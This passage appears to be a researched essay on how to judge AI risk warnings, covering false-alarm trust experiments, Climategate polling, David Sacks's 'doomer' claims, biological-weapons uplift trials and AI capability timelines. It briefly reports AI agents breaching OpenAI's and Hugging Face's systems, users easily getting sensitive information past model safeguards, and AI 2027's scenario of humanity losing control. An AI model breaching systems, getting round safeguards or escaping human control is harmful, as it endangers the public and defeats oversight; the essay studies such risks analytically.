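Trust fell slightly as false alarms became more common. The share of warnings that proved false rose from 53% for the computer that issued warnings least readily to 68% for the one that issued them most readily, and trust fell by less than half a point. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, LeClerc and Joslyn believed this was the first evidence from a controlled experiment that false alarms have this effect on decisions about the weather, and they called the effect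 moderate.

Showing people the probability worked better than warning them less often. Average trust across all settings was 2.49 with advice alone and 2.74 with advice and a probability. With the computer set at 20%, participants who also saw the probability made better decisions and followed the advice more closely, but the gain in trust was not quite statistically significant. Among people who saw only the advice, raising the setting from 20% to 30% did not significantly change decisions, compliance or trust.

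The computer that warned least often got the highest average trust, even though it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. An expert panel could likewise protect its reputation for a while by leaving out uncertain warnings, but its readers would be less informed about the risks. The analogy is loose because people in the experiment saw dozens of warnings and usually learned the outcome at once, while a minister gets one report a year and may wait five years to find out whether it was right.

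### What happened to public trust after 2009

Polls better show how large the effect is outside a laboratory, but they cannot isolate the effect of the glacier error. In November 2009, a few weeks before the error was reported, someone stole thousands of emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in England and put them online. Opponents took phrases out of context and alleged a conspiracy. Researchers gave most of their attention to this episode, which journalists called Climategate.

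*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared nationally representative surveys of Americans from 2008 and 2010. Belief in climate change, concern about its risks and trust in scientists had all fallen significantly. The researchers concluded that Climategate had contributed, but also considered other possible causes, including the poor economy, a new administration and Congress, shrinking news coverage and an abnormal winter. They found that trust in scientists fell mainly among people with strongly individualistic or conservative views, and that Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than other sources on global warming.

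The effect also seems to have been short-lived. Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014) summarises a study of online searches for climate terms by William Anderegg, then at Princeton, and Gregory Goldsmith, then at Oxford. Heavy news coverage set off bursts of searching, but the volume soon returned to its earlier level. Searches for a term they took as a sign of scepticism were less common in the year after the events than in the year before. Searches are a poor measure of trust, since a person can stop believing scientists without typing anything, but Anderegg and Goldsmith also cited independent polls in which the events had very little effect on American opinion.

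These events apparently included the glacier error. The Week's *What impact did 'Climategate' have on public opinion?*, an article about the same research, described the error alongside the emails. It attributed the paragraph to the IPCC's "Working Group 4", which does not exist, but described the glacier claim correctly. People can remember a failed prediction for years without remembering where it came from.

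Together, the two studies suggest a real but temporary loss of trust, mostly among people whose politics already inclined them to doubt. Some of these people were probably only looking for an excuse, but the unequal loss does not prove it, because sound reasoning can also produce a larger drop in people who start with less trust. Suppose a second reader shares every assumption in the first calculation except that she starts out only 50% sure the report is careful. After one miss of a 90% claim, her trust should fall to 20%, a drop of 30 points, compared with 21 for the reader who started at 90%.

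To separate lasting harm to trust from opponents' use of an error, researchers would have to follow people who trusted a report before the error and survey them again several years later. The American surveys come closest to this, and they show little sign that one scandal turned many trusting people into lasting doubters. Opponents can still use an error long after trust has recovered in polls. The glacier paragraph also led to an outside review of the IPCC and took up months of its leaders' attention, regardless of its effect on public opinion.

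Polls are also only partly reassuring because assessment reports are written for governments, and a few officials who stop listening can matter more than a small change in national opinion.

### David Sacks and the "doomer narratives"

On 9 August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) gives his title, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the statement in full.

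By his account, the doomers had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading AI model would improve itself, leave every competitor behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. He observed instead that the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising. He welcomed the competition between five large American companies and thought it made a monopoly on power less likely. He also concluded that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself".

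Sacks's statement was more careful than its most quoted line. He acknowledged that the models had improved strongly and wrote that the situation could change. He did not name GPT-5 and relied on a pattern across several companies, although people naturally read the post as a verdict on the new model. His main observation, that no company was widening its lead over the rest, was also relevant evidence, because a widening lead is roughly what one would expect if one company's AI had already begun to improve itself rapidly.

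Sacks went much further, applying the fact that the most dramatic version of his opponents' view had not happened yet to the rest of their view. The lack of a take-off by August 2025 could not refute forecasts of one for later years. AI 2027, a widely read scenario published that April, had set its take-off in 2027. Some warnings about AI also did not depend on a single company getting far ahead. People can lose their jobs, or criminals can get help with an attack, when five companies have equally good models.

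Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, written within about a week, also disputed the evidence. GPT-5 was not a much larger model than its predecessors, so its modest improvement was weak evidence about whether progress was slowing. OpenAI had given a refinement a name that people expected to mean a big step. GPT-5 was right on the existing exponential trend in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Transformer worried that people like Sacks would come away with "a false sense of security".

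As of the end of 2026, his narrow observation has held up fairly well. Several companies still compete at the frontier, and none has left the others far behind. His broader inference that AGI and its dangers were overhyped has held up poorly. The administration he advised had effectively ended safety-testing requirements in its first days, but by the spring of 2026 it was worried about Anthropic's Mythos model. Officials considered the model a national security risk because it was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. That summer, AI agents breached OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

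Sacks did not change his conclusion. In September 2026 he told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). The same week, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported his suggestion that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had prompted new calls for AI reform, was "orchestrated". His argument had shifted from the state of the models in 2025 to the motives of the people giving the warnings. He may weigh the new evidence differently, but it looks as though the releases of August 2025 were an occasion for him to state his view rather than his main reason for holding it.

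Other officials responded when they saw what a particular model could do, which suggests that people can still be persuaded after an accusation of false alarm. The accusation may still have delayed their response. Nobody knows what the White House would have done between August 2025 and the following spring if the conversation after GPT-5 had gone differently.

### When a false alarm is not a mistake

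Critics say that people who warn about AI are crying wolf, because new models keep coming out and the world hasn't ended. Marcus fears that the public will have stopped listening by the time true AGI arrives. LeClerc's experiment gives this fear some support, since people trusted the computer less when it gave more false alarms.

But the same experiment also shows that good advice can produce many false alarms. Salting cost $1,000 and an untreated freeze cost $5,000, so the right policy was to salt when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Under that policy, 29 of the 45 warnings were false alarms, yet a computer that was wrong less often served the town worse. The right threshold for acting is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents, so when the loss is very large and the precaution costs little, most justified warnings will not be followed by the event. Someone who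 puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and asks for safety tests has not predicted a catastrophe, and its absence does not show that the warning was wrong.

This reply only works for people who said 10%, and some campaigners have spoken as though disaster were certain. It also depends on precautions being cheap. If salting cost $4,000, the threshold would be 80%, and people would be right to ignore a computer that kept giving warnings at 20%. Stopping AI development for years would cost far more than running tests, so a government can reasonably demand a higher probability before doing it.

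Another reply is that people prevent some disasters by heeding the warning. In the 1990s programmers spent years repairing software that stored the year as two digits and might have failed when 1999 became 2000. The date passed quietly, and many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. In LeClerc's town, salt had no effect on the temperature, so everyone could see in the morning whether the warning had been right. But when a precaution removes the danger itself, the outcome looks the same whether or not the warning was needed.

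For the same reason, defenders can use this argument to excuse any warning. It is convincing only if they said beforehand what would happen without action and can compare the outcome with something, such as systems that nobody repaired. An AI report can help by wording such a warning as a projection, such as that attacks will increase *unless* companies add safeguards. If companies add them, the outcome doesn't show whether the projection was right.

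A third defence is that being early by a few years is not the same as being wrong. Suppose experts warn in 2026 of a dangerous capability by 2028, and it arrives in 2031. Scorers should count that forecast as a miss, but a government that began preparing in 2026 will probably be better off than one that dismissed the warning in 2029. The weakness of this defence is that forecasters can keep extending "a few years" indefinitely unless they state a window. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton put the arrival of AI smarter than humans at 5 to 20 years away, so critics can fairly call him wrong if it has not arrived by 2043, but not much earlier.

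A prediction that comes true late is also no help to someone who relied on the exact date. An official who moved money out of another programme to meet a 2028 deadline has a fair complaint in 2029, even if the capability arrives two years later.

Many forecasts about AI have erred by underestimating it, though talk of crying wolf assumes that they err by being too alarming. The forecasters in the February 2026 Safety Report gave even odds that AI would reach a certain mathematics score by 2030, and it apparently did so within months. Marcus wrote in the summer of 2025 that he saw no evidence of language models outcompeting human scientists and technologists except in "menial work, like autocomplete for coding". That judgement is now out of date too. Participants judged the volcanologist less credible when the lava went further than expected, and a panel that sets its dates late to avoid embarrassment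 risks the same loss of credibility.

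## Claims that AI helps people make biological weapons

Warnings about AI and biological weapons are mostly claims about uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with a baseline such as the internet alone. They are usually findings rather than forecasts, and they seldom mention a year. But they go out of date as quickly as the models that researchers tested, and they are frightening enough that critics will remember a mistake. A panel can also err by being too reassuring, which in this field could do far more harm than damaging its reputation.

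### How researchers measure uplift

In a typical uplift study, researchers split people at random into two groups and give everyone the same task. One group can use the internet, and the other can use the internet and an AI model. If 10% of people succeed with the internet alone and 15% succeed with AI as well, the risk ratio is 15 divided by 10, or 1.5. ("Risk" comes from medical statistics and here just means the chance of succeeding.)

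A ratio alone doesn't show how common success is. A rise from 1 person in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 has a ratio of 2, and so does a rise from 40% to 80%. Careful researchers also give a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of ratios that fit their data. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with AI making no difference.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who study AI help with weapons directly, or publish the results, may even unintentionally break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. They therefore use harmless stand-in tasks that need similar skills. They often also switch off the model's safeguards to learn what it could do for someone who got round them.

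No proxy test fully measures whether AI helps people make biological weapons. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, compares naming the capital of Laos from memory with picking it from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both test geography, but a person can pick correctly from the list without already knowing the answer. Similarly, a model may spot errors that testers inserted into a published laboratory protocol and still be little help to someone whose own experiment has failed. A good written plan can also fail in the laboratory, and success in a well-stocked laboratory does not show that a person could equip one secretly.

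### From test scores to the laboratory

Early trials found little evidence that AI helped. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that AI made no statistically significant difference to written attack plans in a 2023 experiment. In OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, published in January 2024, neither the 50 biologists nor the 50 students became significantly more accurate. Anthropic's laboratory pilot that year had eight participants and found no uplift, although even those with only the internet did surprisingly well on the basic tasks. These results are now mainly of historical interest because companies have long since replaced the models tested.

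Scores on written tests then rose quickly. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about what has gone wrong in difficult laboratory work, and its makers wrote them so that nobody could simply look up the answers. Ho and Berg (2025) note in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of them. Because the experts' average was so low, a model could outperform nearly all of them and still get most of the questions wrong.

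Before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and people who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%, which is 2.53 times as high. All the participants made critical errors.

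The groups are too small to give a precise ratio. Anthropic reported each of these averages with a margin of ±13 percentage points. If that margin is the spread between participants, a rough calculation gives a 95% interval for the ratio of about 1.7 to 3.6. If it is the uncertainty of the average itself, the interval is wider.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of them had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 could program and worked either with AI or without it throughout. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, and they outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone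 than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as possible. The study has weaknesses, including that some participants found the text of a few questions online, but they seem too minor to explain a fourfold difference.

The largest public trial took place in a real laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

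Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* on 18 February 2026. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) of the 76 without it.

| Task | People | Ratio, with AI to without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an acquisition plan | 8–10 per group | 2.53 | roughly 1.7–3.6, or wider |
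| Solving biology problems at a computer | 57 | 4.16 | 2.63–6.87 |
| Completing all three core laboratory tasks | 153 | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Completing a typical laboratory task (pooled estimate) | 153 | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

All four rows cover models of about the same generation, and the two larger studies had several models in common. The same AI that made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks made no clear difference to whether they finished the laboratory work. The evidence can therefore strongly support a claim that "AI provides uplift" in biology for one task and not for another.

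### Why the null result does not show that AI had no effect

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate. A trial with so few successes can easily miss a real effect.

If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference, by Hong and colleagues' own calculation. Even if AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, at which 150 people would have been plenty.

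The researchers also combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In cell culture, the task where AI seemed to help most, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For novices using the models of mid-2025, the trial is therefore weak evidence of a modest benefit and fairly good evidence against a very large one.

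Some people took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Researchers at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND re-examined the transcripts and found another cause (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They looked at a choice that participants made entirely at the computer before starting one of the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them went on to succeed. The other 44 appeared to have failed because of poor hands-on skills.

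The laboratory notebooks showed that many of the 56 people had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 started the hands-on work with a plan that could have succeeded. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, about twice the rate that the original count implied. The models often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

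They infer that a new trial could find more uplift. This seems likely, although people who planned well may also have been better at hands-on work, and better advice from a model helps only if novices can follow it.

### What forecasters expected

While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its result. They included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the median forecasts with the actual result.

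| | Complete the core tasks with internet only | Complete them with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert fell between the virologists and the superforecasters. The virologists, who knew the work best, did worst, mainly because they overrated novices in general. Judging by the ratio of each group's medians, the virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The virologists may have been closer on how much AI would help. The groups were small, though, so the differences between them are uncertain.

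After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Thirty did not change their estimates. A small change seems right because the trial had so little power to detect an effect.

Their forecasts for a repeat of the trial look more doubtful. They expected 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks if Active Site ran the trial again with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. For 2026, the middle half of the forecasters gave figures between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. Chance alone could easily move the result by more than that. The forecasters seem to have stayed close to the result they had just seen, and they answered before the reanalysis showed how many failures began with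 bad advice. Their 2026 forecast may well be too low, even though they guessed too high for 2025.

### The Safety Report and the trial that followed it

The Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, 15 days before the trial's results. According to the report, studies and new tests suggested AI could give "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone", but larger studies were needed to confirm this.

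Much of the surrounding section held up well. The Safety Report called the evidence of real-world uplift mixed, and later the evidence became more mixed. The report correctly said that larger studies were needed. It also said that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had helped to fund a further uplift study that had not yet reported results. The Forum helped to fund Active Site's trial, so an attentive official would have known to look out for it. Hong and colleagues cited the Safety Report on how little was known about whether good test scores lead to better laboratory work.

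The phrase "weapons development assistance" became open to criticism because it covers everything from answering a question to helping someone produce a virus, and the evidence came from the easier end of that range. The sentence cited Anthropic's planning trial and the virology test, neither of which involved laboratory work. Elsewhere in the section, the writers called Anthropic's trial a "real-world uplift study", which is hard to defend for a two-day writing exercise. They also criticized earlier trials for small samples without mentioning that Anthropic's groups had 8 to 10 people.

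The new trial did not refute the sentence. Providing information is a kind of assistance, and Zhang and colleagues' study, published the same month, strongly supports "substantially more" for problems solved at a computer. But a minister who reads about help with developing weapons will probably picture someone in a laboratory. A critic could print the phrase next to 5.2% and 6.6%, and most people would conclude that the experts had exaggerated.

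Adding "in written and computer-based tasks" to the sentence would have removed most of this risk, and the writers could have added it with the evidence they had. Waiting for the trial would have been worse, because the field moves so fast that another important study is nearly always under way.

### "Could not rule out"

The Safety Report's executive summary states that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after they "could not exclude the possibility" that the models could help novices make biological weapons. This is an accurate account of what companies did, but readers can easily mistake it for a finding about what AI can do.

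Before its trial, Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4 scored 2.53, but Anthropic judged this too close to the 2.8 threshold to rule out that the model needed stricter protection, known as AI Safety Level 3. That was sensible, given how imprecise the ratio was. *Activating ASL3 Protections* stated that Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether the model needed these measures, and that it might remove them if further tests were reassuring.

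People can mistake a precaution against a possible danger for proof that the danger is real. Something similar happened as people repeated Anthropic's result. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's Jared Kaplan described performance with the model as "significantly greater" than with Google search or earlier models. Zhang and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's trials had shown "notable uplift on bioweapons acquisition". Neither statement misreports the scores, but the participants had only written plans, and the uplift was below the level of concern by Anthropic's own standard.

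The phrase can also reflect weak testing rather than a dangerous model, because a company that has never run a trial cannot rule anything out. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic, though it evidently leaves out OpenAI's trial of the much older GPT-4. Ho and Berg add that outsiders cannot see how Anthropic chose its thresholds or what its graders rewarded. With a control group at 25%, a ratio of 5 would require an impossible score of 125%.

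Several such statements provide little more evidence than one. The Safety Report describes precautionary decisions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models had similar strengths, and the companies faced the same shortage of laboratory evidence, so their decisions are not independent signs of danger.

The phrase is still informative. Companies could once point out that their models did worse than experts on biology tests, but by 2025 many no longer could. Their inability to rule out the risk reflects a real improvement in the models as well as the limits of the tests. An assessment report can convey both by stating what the company measured, what it could not rule out and what it did as a result.

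### Dario Amodei's two to three years

Some claims about uplift come with a date. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes a six-month study with biosecurity experts that found AI could fill in some of the difficult steps in causing biological harm, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI would supply "all the missing pieces" unless suitable safeguards were in place first.

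His spoken version, given the same day, left out the condition. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes him going straight from the missing pieces to "many more actors" carrying out large-scale attacks. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* changed the date to "as little as two years" and did not mention the third year.

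The two years after the hearing ended on 25 July 2025, halfway through Active Site's trial. The trial came close to Amodei's condition because its models ran without their usual filters. Very few novices completed the core tasks, and AI made no clear difference. The models also recommended wrong materials and generated wrong sequences, so they had not filled in all the missing pieces. If the two-year version is read as a forecast about novices, it did not come true.

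The evidence is much less clear for July 2026, when the window closed. Models had stopped making several of the mistakes that held people back in 2025, but we cannot infer from this how many novices would now succeed. Amodei's original statement may be impossible to score, because "a substantial risk" could mean 10% or 60%, and he did not say who would have to succeed at what. An absence of attacks would not count against him either, because he was describing what people could do without safeguards, and companies, including his own, added them.

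He was right that models would become more capable. Within two years, they went from filling in some steps unreliably to outscoring most virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. But he told the senators that he was describing his company's study only "at a very coarse level of detail", so outsiders had no way to judge whether his forecast of two to three years was a reasonable extrapolation from it.

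### The best arguments for doubt and for worry

Sceptics can point out that the trial was far easier than a real attack. Active Site provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, and participants did not have to hide their work or combine their separate tasks into one project. About 94% still failed to complete the core tasks. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Ho and Berg cite virologists who say that the laboratories needed for such work are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. On this view, better advice does little for someone who lacks the skills and a laboratory.

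The most worried experts reply that the average novice is the wrong person to study, because an attack needs only a few people, who may have scientific training, more than eight weeks and a much stronger motive than hourly pay. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of those with access never showed the models a picture of their work. Since models often did better alone than with a novice using them, uplift could grow as people learn to use them, even if the models stopped improving. The safeguards are also imperfect, as 89.6% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite them.

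The evidence on practical skill also partly supports each side. More than half of the people without AI succeeded at cell culture, far more than the researchers expected for a task that people usually learn from a mentor. But almost none of them completed all three core tasks.

In an essay for METR, one of the trial's authors takes the result to mean that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from test scores alone, but warns that such trials may underestimate what AI can do outside them. That seems a fair reading. The sceptics have the better evidence on novices using mid-2025 models, but they have far less on trained people or on the models of late 2026, which matter more to a government deciding what to do now.

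Governments also don't need proof of uplift to justify cheap precautions. If an outbreak that does $1 trillion of damage has a 0.2% chance of happening in a single year, the expected loss for that year is $2 billion. AI would account for only part of that, but even a small part would justify a lot of testing, given that Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million.

### What a claim about uplift has to include

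The model's date is the most important detail in a claim, because the other details can stay true while the models change. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site was running its trial, and by the time the results appeared, newer models were already overtaking the main ones it had tested. A present-tense sentence about what "AI" can do applies a measurement from the summer of 2025 to whatever model the reader is using.

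The claim should next specify the users and the task. A result for novices is weak evidence about virologists, and the ratio was 4.16 for work at a computer but 0.79 for the core laboratory work. The baseline should include what people without AI could use and how often they succeeded. If only one novice in 1,000 can do something with the internet alone, a ratio of 5 still leaves 995 who can't do it with AI. A much smaller ratio can add far more people when half can already do it.

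The interval shows how large an effect the study could have missed. Readers may take "no significant difference" as good news if they don't see the interval. A range of "between a quarter and two and a half times as likely to succeed" shows that the researchers could not tell whether AI helped or hindered.

With these details, the Safety Report's sentence might have read: "In a 2025 company trial with 8 to 10 people per group, plans written with a new AI model without safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as plans written with only the internet. The true ratio could plausibly be below 2 or above 3, and no large trial has yet reported whether such help carries over to laboratory work." This is longer and less striking than "substantially more", but on 18 February it would still have been accurate except for the last clause, which made clear what kind of result would change it.

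## Claims about when AI will reach a given capability

Amodei estimated two to three years by assuming that AI models would keep improving as they had so far. Most published dates for AI capabilities come from either a more careful version of that method or a survey of experts. Both methods have produced some dates that were too early and others that were too late.

### Extending a trend

Both AI assessment reports rely on METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its hundred or more software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model several times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model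 works. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a task that takes a person two hours several times faster than the person would.

If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, anyone can calculate its future length:

task length = starting length × 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time)

Bengio and colleagues started from a task length of 30 minutes at 80% success and used a doubling time of seven months, roughly the rate of the previous six years. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave a range of four to seven months. If growth is counted for 25 months from December 2025, when the Safety Report's evidence ends, a seven-month doubling time would give 3.57 doublings and a task length of about 6 hours. A four-month doubling time would give 6.25 doublings and about 38 hours.

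| Date | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| January 2027 | 1.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| January 2028 | 5.9 hours | 38 hours |
| January 2030 | 64 hours | 2,435 hours |

By 2030, the two ends of the UN panel's range reach eight working days and more than a working year, which is about 2,000 hours. A mistake about the starting length matters much less. If the true starting length was an hour, every milestone arrives one doubling time earlier, however far away it is.

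Bengio and colleagues used the slower rate to project that, if the trend continued, AI would complete several-hour software projects by 2027 or 2028 and several-day projects by the end of the decade. AI reached the first milestone in the spring of 2026. On 8 May, METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview to its measurements with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The formula gives about 50 minutes for that date at the slower rate and 75 minutes at the faster one.

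This doesn't refute the projection, because it assumed the trend would continue at the same pace and the trend sped up, but that doesn't help an official who planned for 2027.

Two figures from different versions of METR's task suite can't establish a new doubling time, but a longer series also points to faster growth. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a year before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months). It also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies devote so much of their computing power to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that they can no longer increase that share as quickly.

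People can also get different dates from the same trend by choosing different success rates. In 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 2.5 hours at 50% success but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80%. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a fivefold difference in horizon moves the predicted date by about 16 months.

The type of task matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times as long on a class of software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check as it is on METR's tasks, where the essay's author had expected a factor of about 4. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, the horizon is probably two or three times shorter than on METR's. At the slower rate of growth, a 20-fold increase takes two and a half years, so a date predicted for "software tasks" in general could easily be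 years off for a particular kind.

METR is also running out of hard tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it acknowledged that even its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. When it added Mythos, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Unless someone builds and times much longer tasks, nobody will be able to tell whether the projection of several days by 2030 came true.

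### Asking experts

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a large panel when an AI model would complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate. The median expert gave even odds of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and it would reach eight hours in September 2027 even at the seven-month rate. The median expert must have expected progress to slow down a lot, or doubted that the trend meant much. This is a legitimate use of judgement, since experts can consider factors that trend lines omit, such as a shortage of money, data or electricity.

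The survey's forecasts for 2026 looked likely to be too low even before it closed. The median expert predicted that the longest 80% horizon of the year would be 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. While the survey was still open, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos.

Expertise in a subject may not help much with predicting dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 with what happened by mid-2025. Across 38 questions, subject experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

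### Dates that were too late

The clearest examples of forecasts that expected progress too late come from mathematics. In January 2025, the best score on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems was 19%. The Safety Report's forecasters gave even odds of a score of 55% by 2027 and of 75% by 2030, but the UN panel reported a score of 88%, higher than both.

The UN panel's chart covers Tiers 1 to 3 of the benchmark and leaves out the fourth and hardest tier. The forecast may have covered only the easier part of those three tiers, which would make it look worse, because models generally do better on easier problems. Models could score below 75% on the easiest quarter only if they got more than 92% of the harder problems right. A mismatch between the problem sets is therefore very unlikely to mean the forecast was right.

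Several AI systems also reached gold-medal standard in 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that this came "significantly earlier than many experts had predicted". Eli Lifland, one of the most successful competitive forecasters, had already written in July 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress" on two standard tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. His remark appears in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a history of its members' forecasts.

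### Dates that were too early

Forecasts of AI capabilities are at least as old as the field. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. His forecast had a date and a fairly clear test, so by 1985 it was plainly wrong.

Recent forecasters have also overshot, but by much less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who forecast the year's benchmark scores overestimated them, though its author didn't think forecasters as a whole should change their views much as a result. That was good advice, because anyone who had concluded from 2025 that forecasts of AI progress run too high would have been poorly prepared for the FrontierMath scores and time horizons of 2026.

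The best-known date that people have called too early is 2027, from the title of AI 2027. About a year remains before that date passes.

### What AI 2027 said

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and had published a fairly successful scenario in 2021. Lifland was also one of the five authors, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

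The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025, AI agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable. By early 2026, AI is automating much of the coding, and in mid-2026 China's government consolidates its AI projects. During 2027, AI advances from automating all coding to superintelligence. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which humanity loses control, and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

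"AI 2027" presented 2027 as the single most likely year for superintelligence to arrive, but did not claim that it would probably arrive that year. In April 2025, Kokotajlo gave even odds of AGI arriving by 2028, and Lifland gave even odds of it arriving by 2031.

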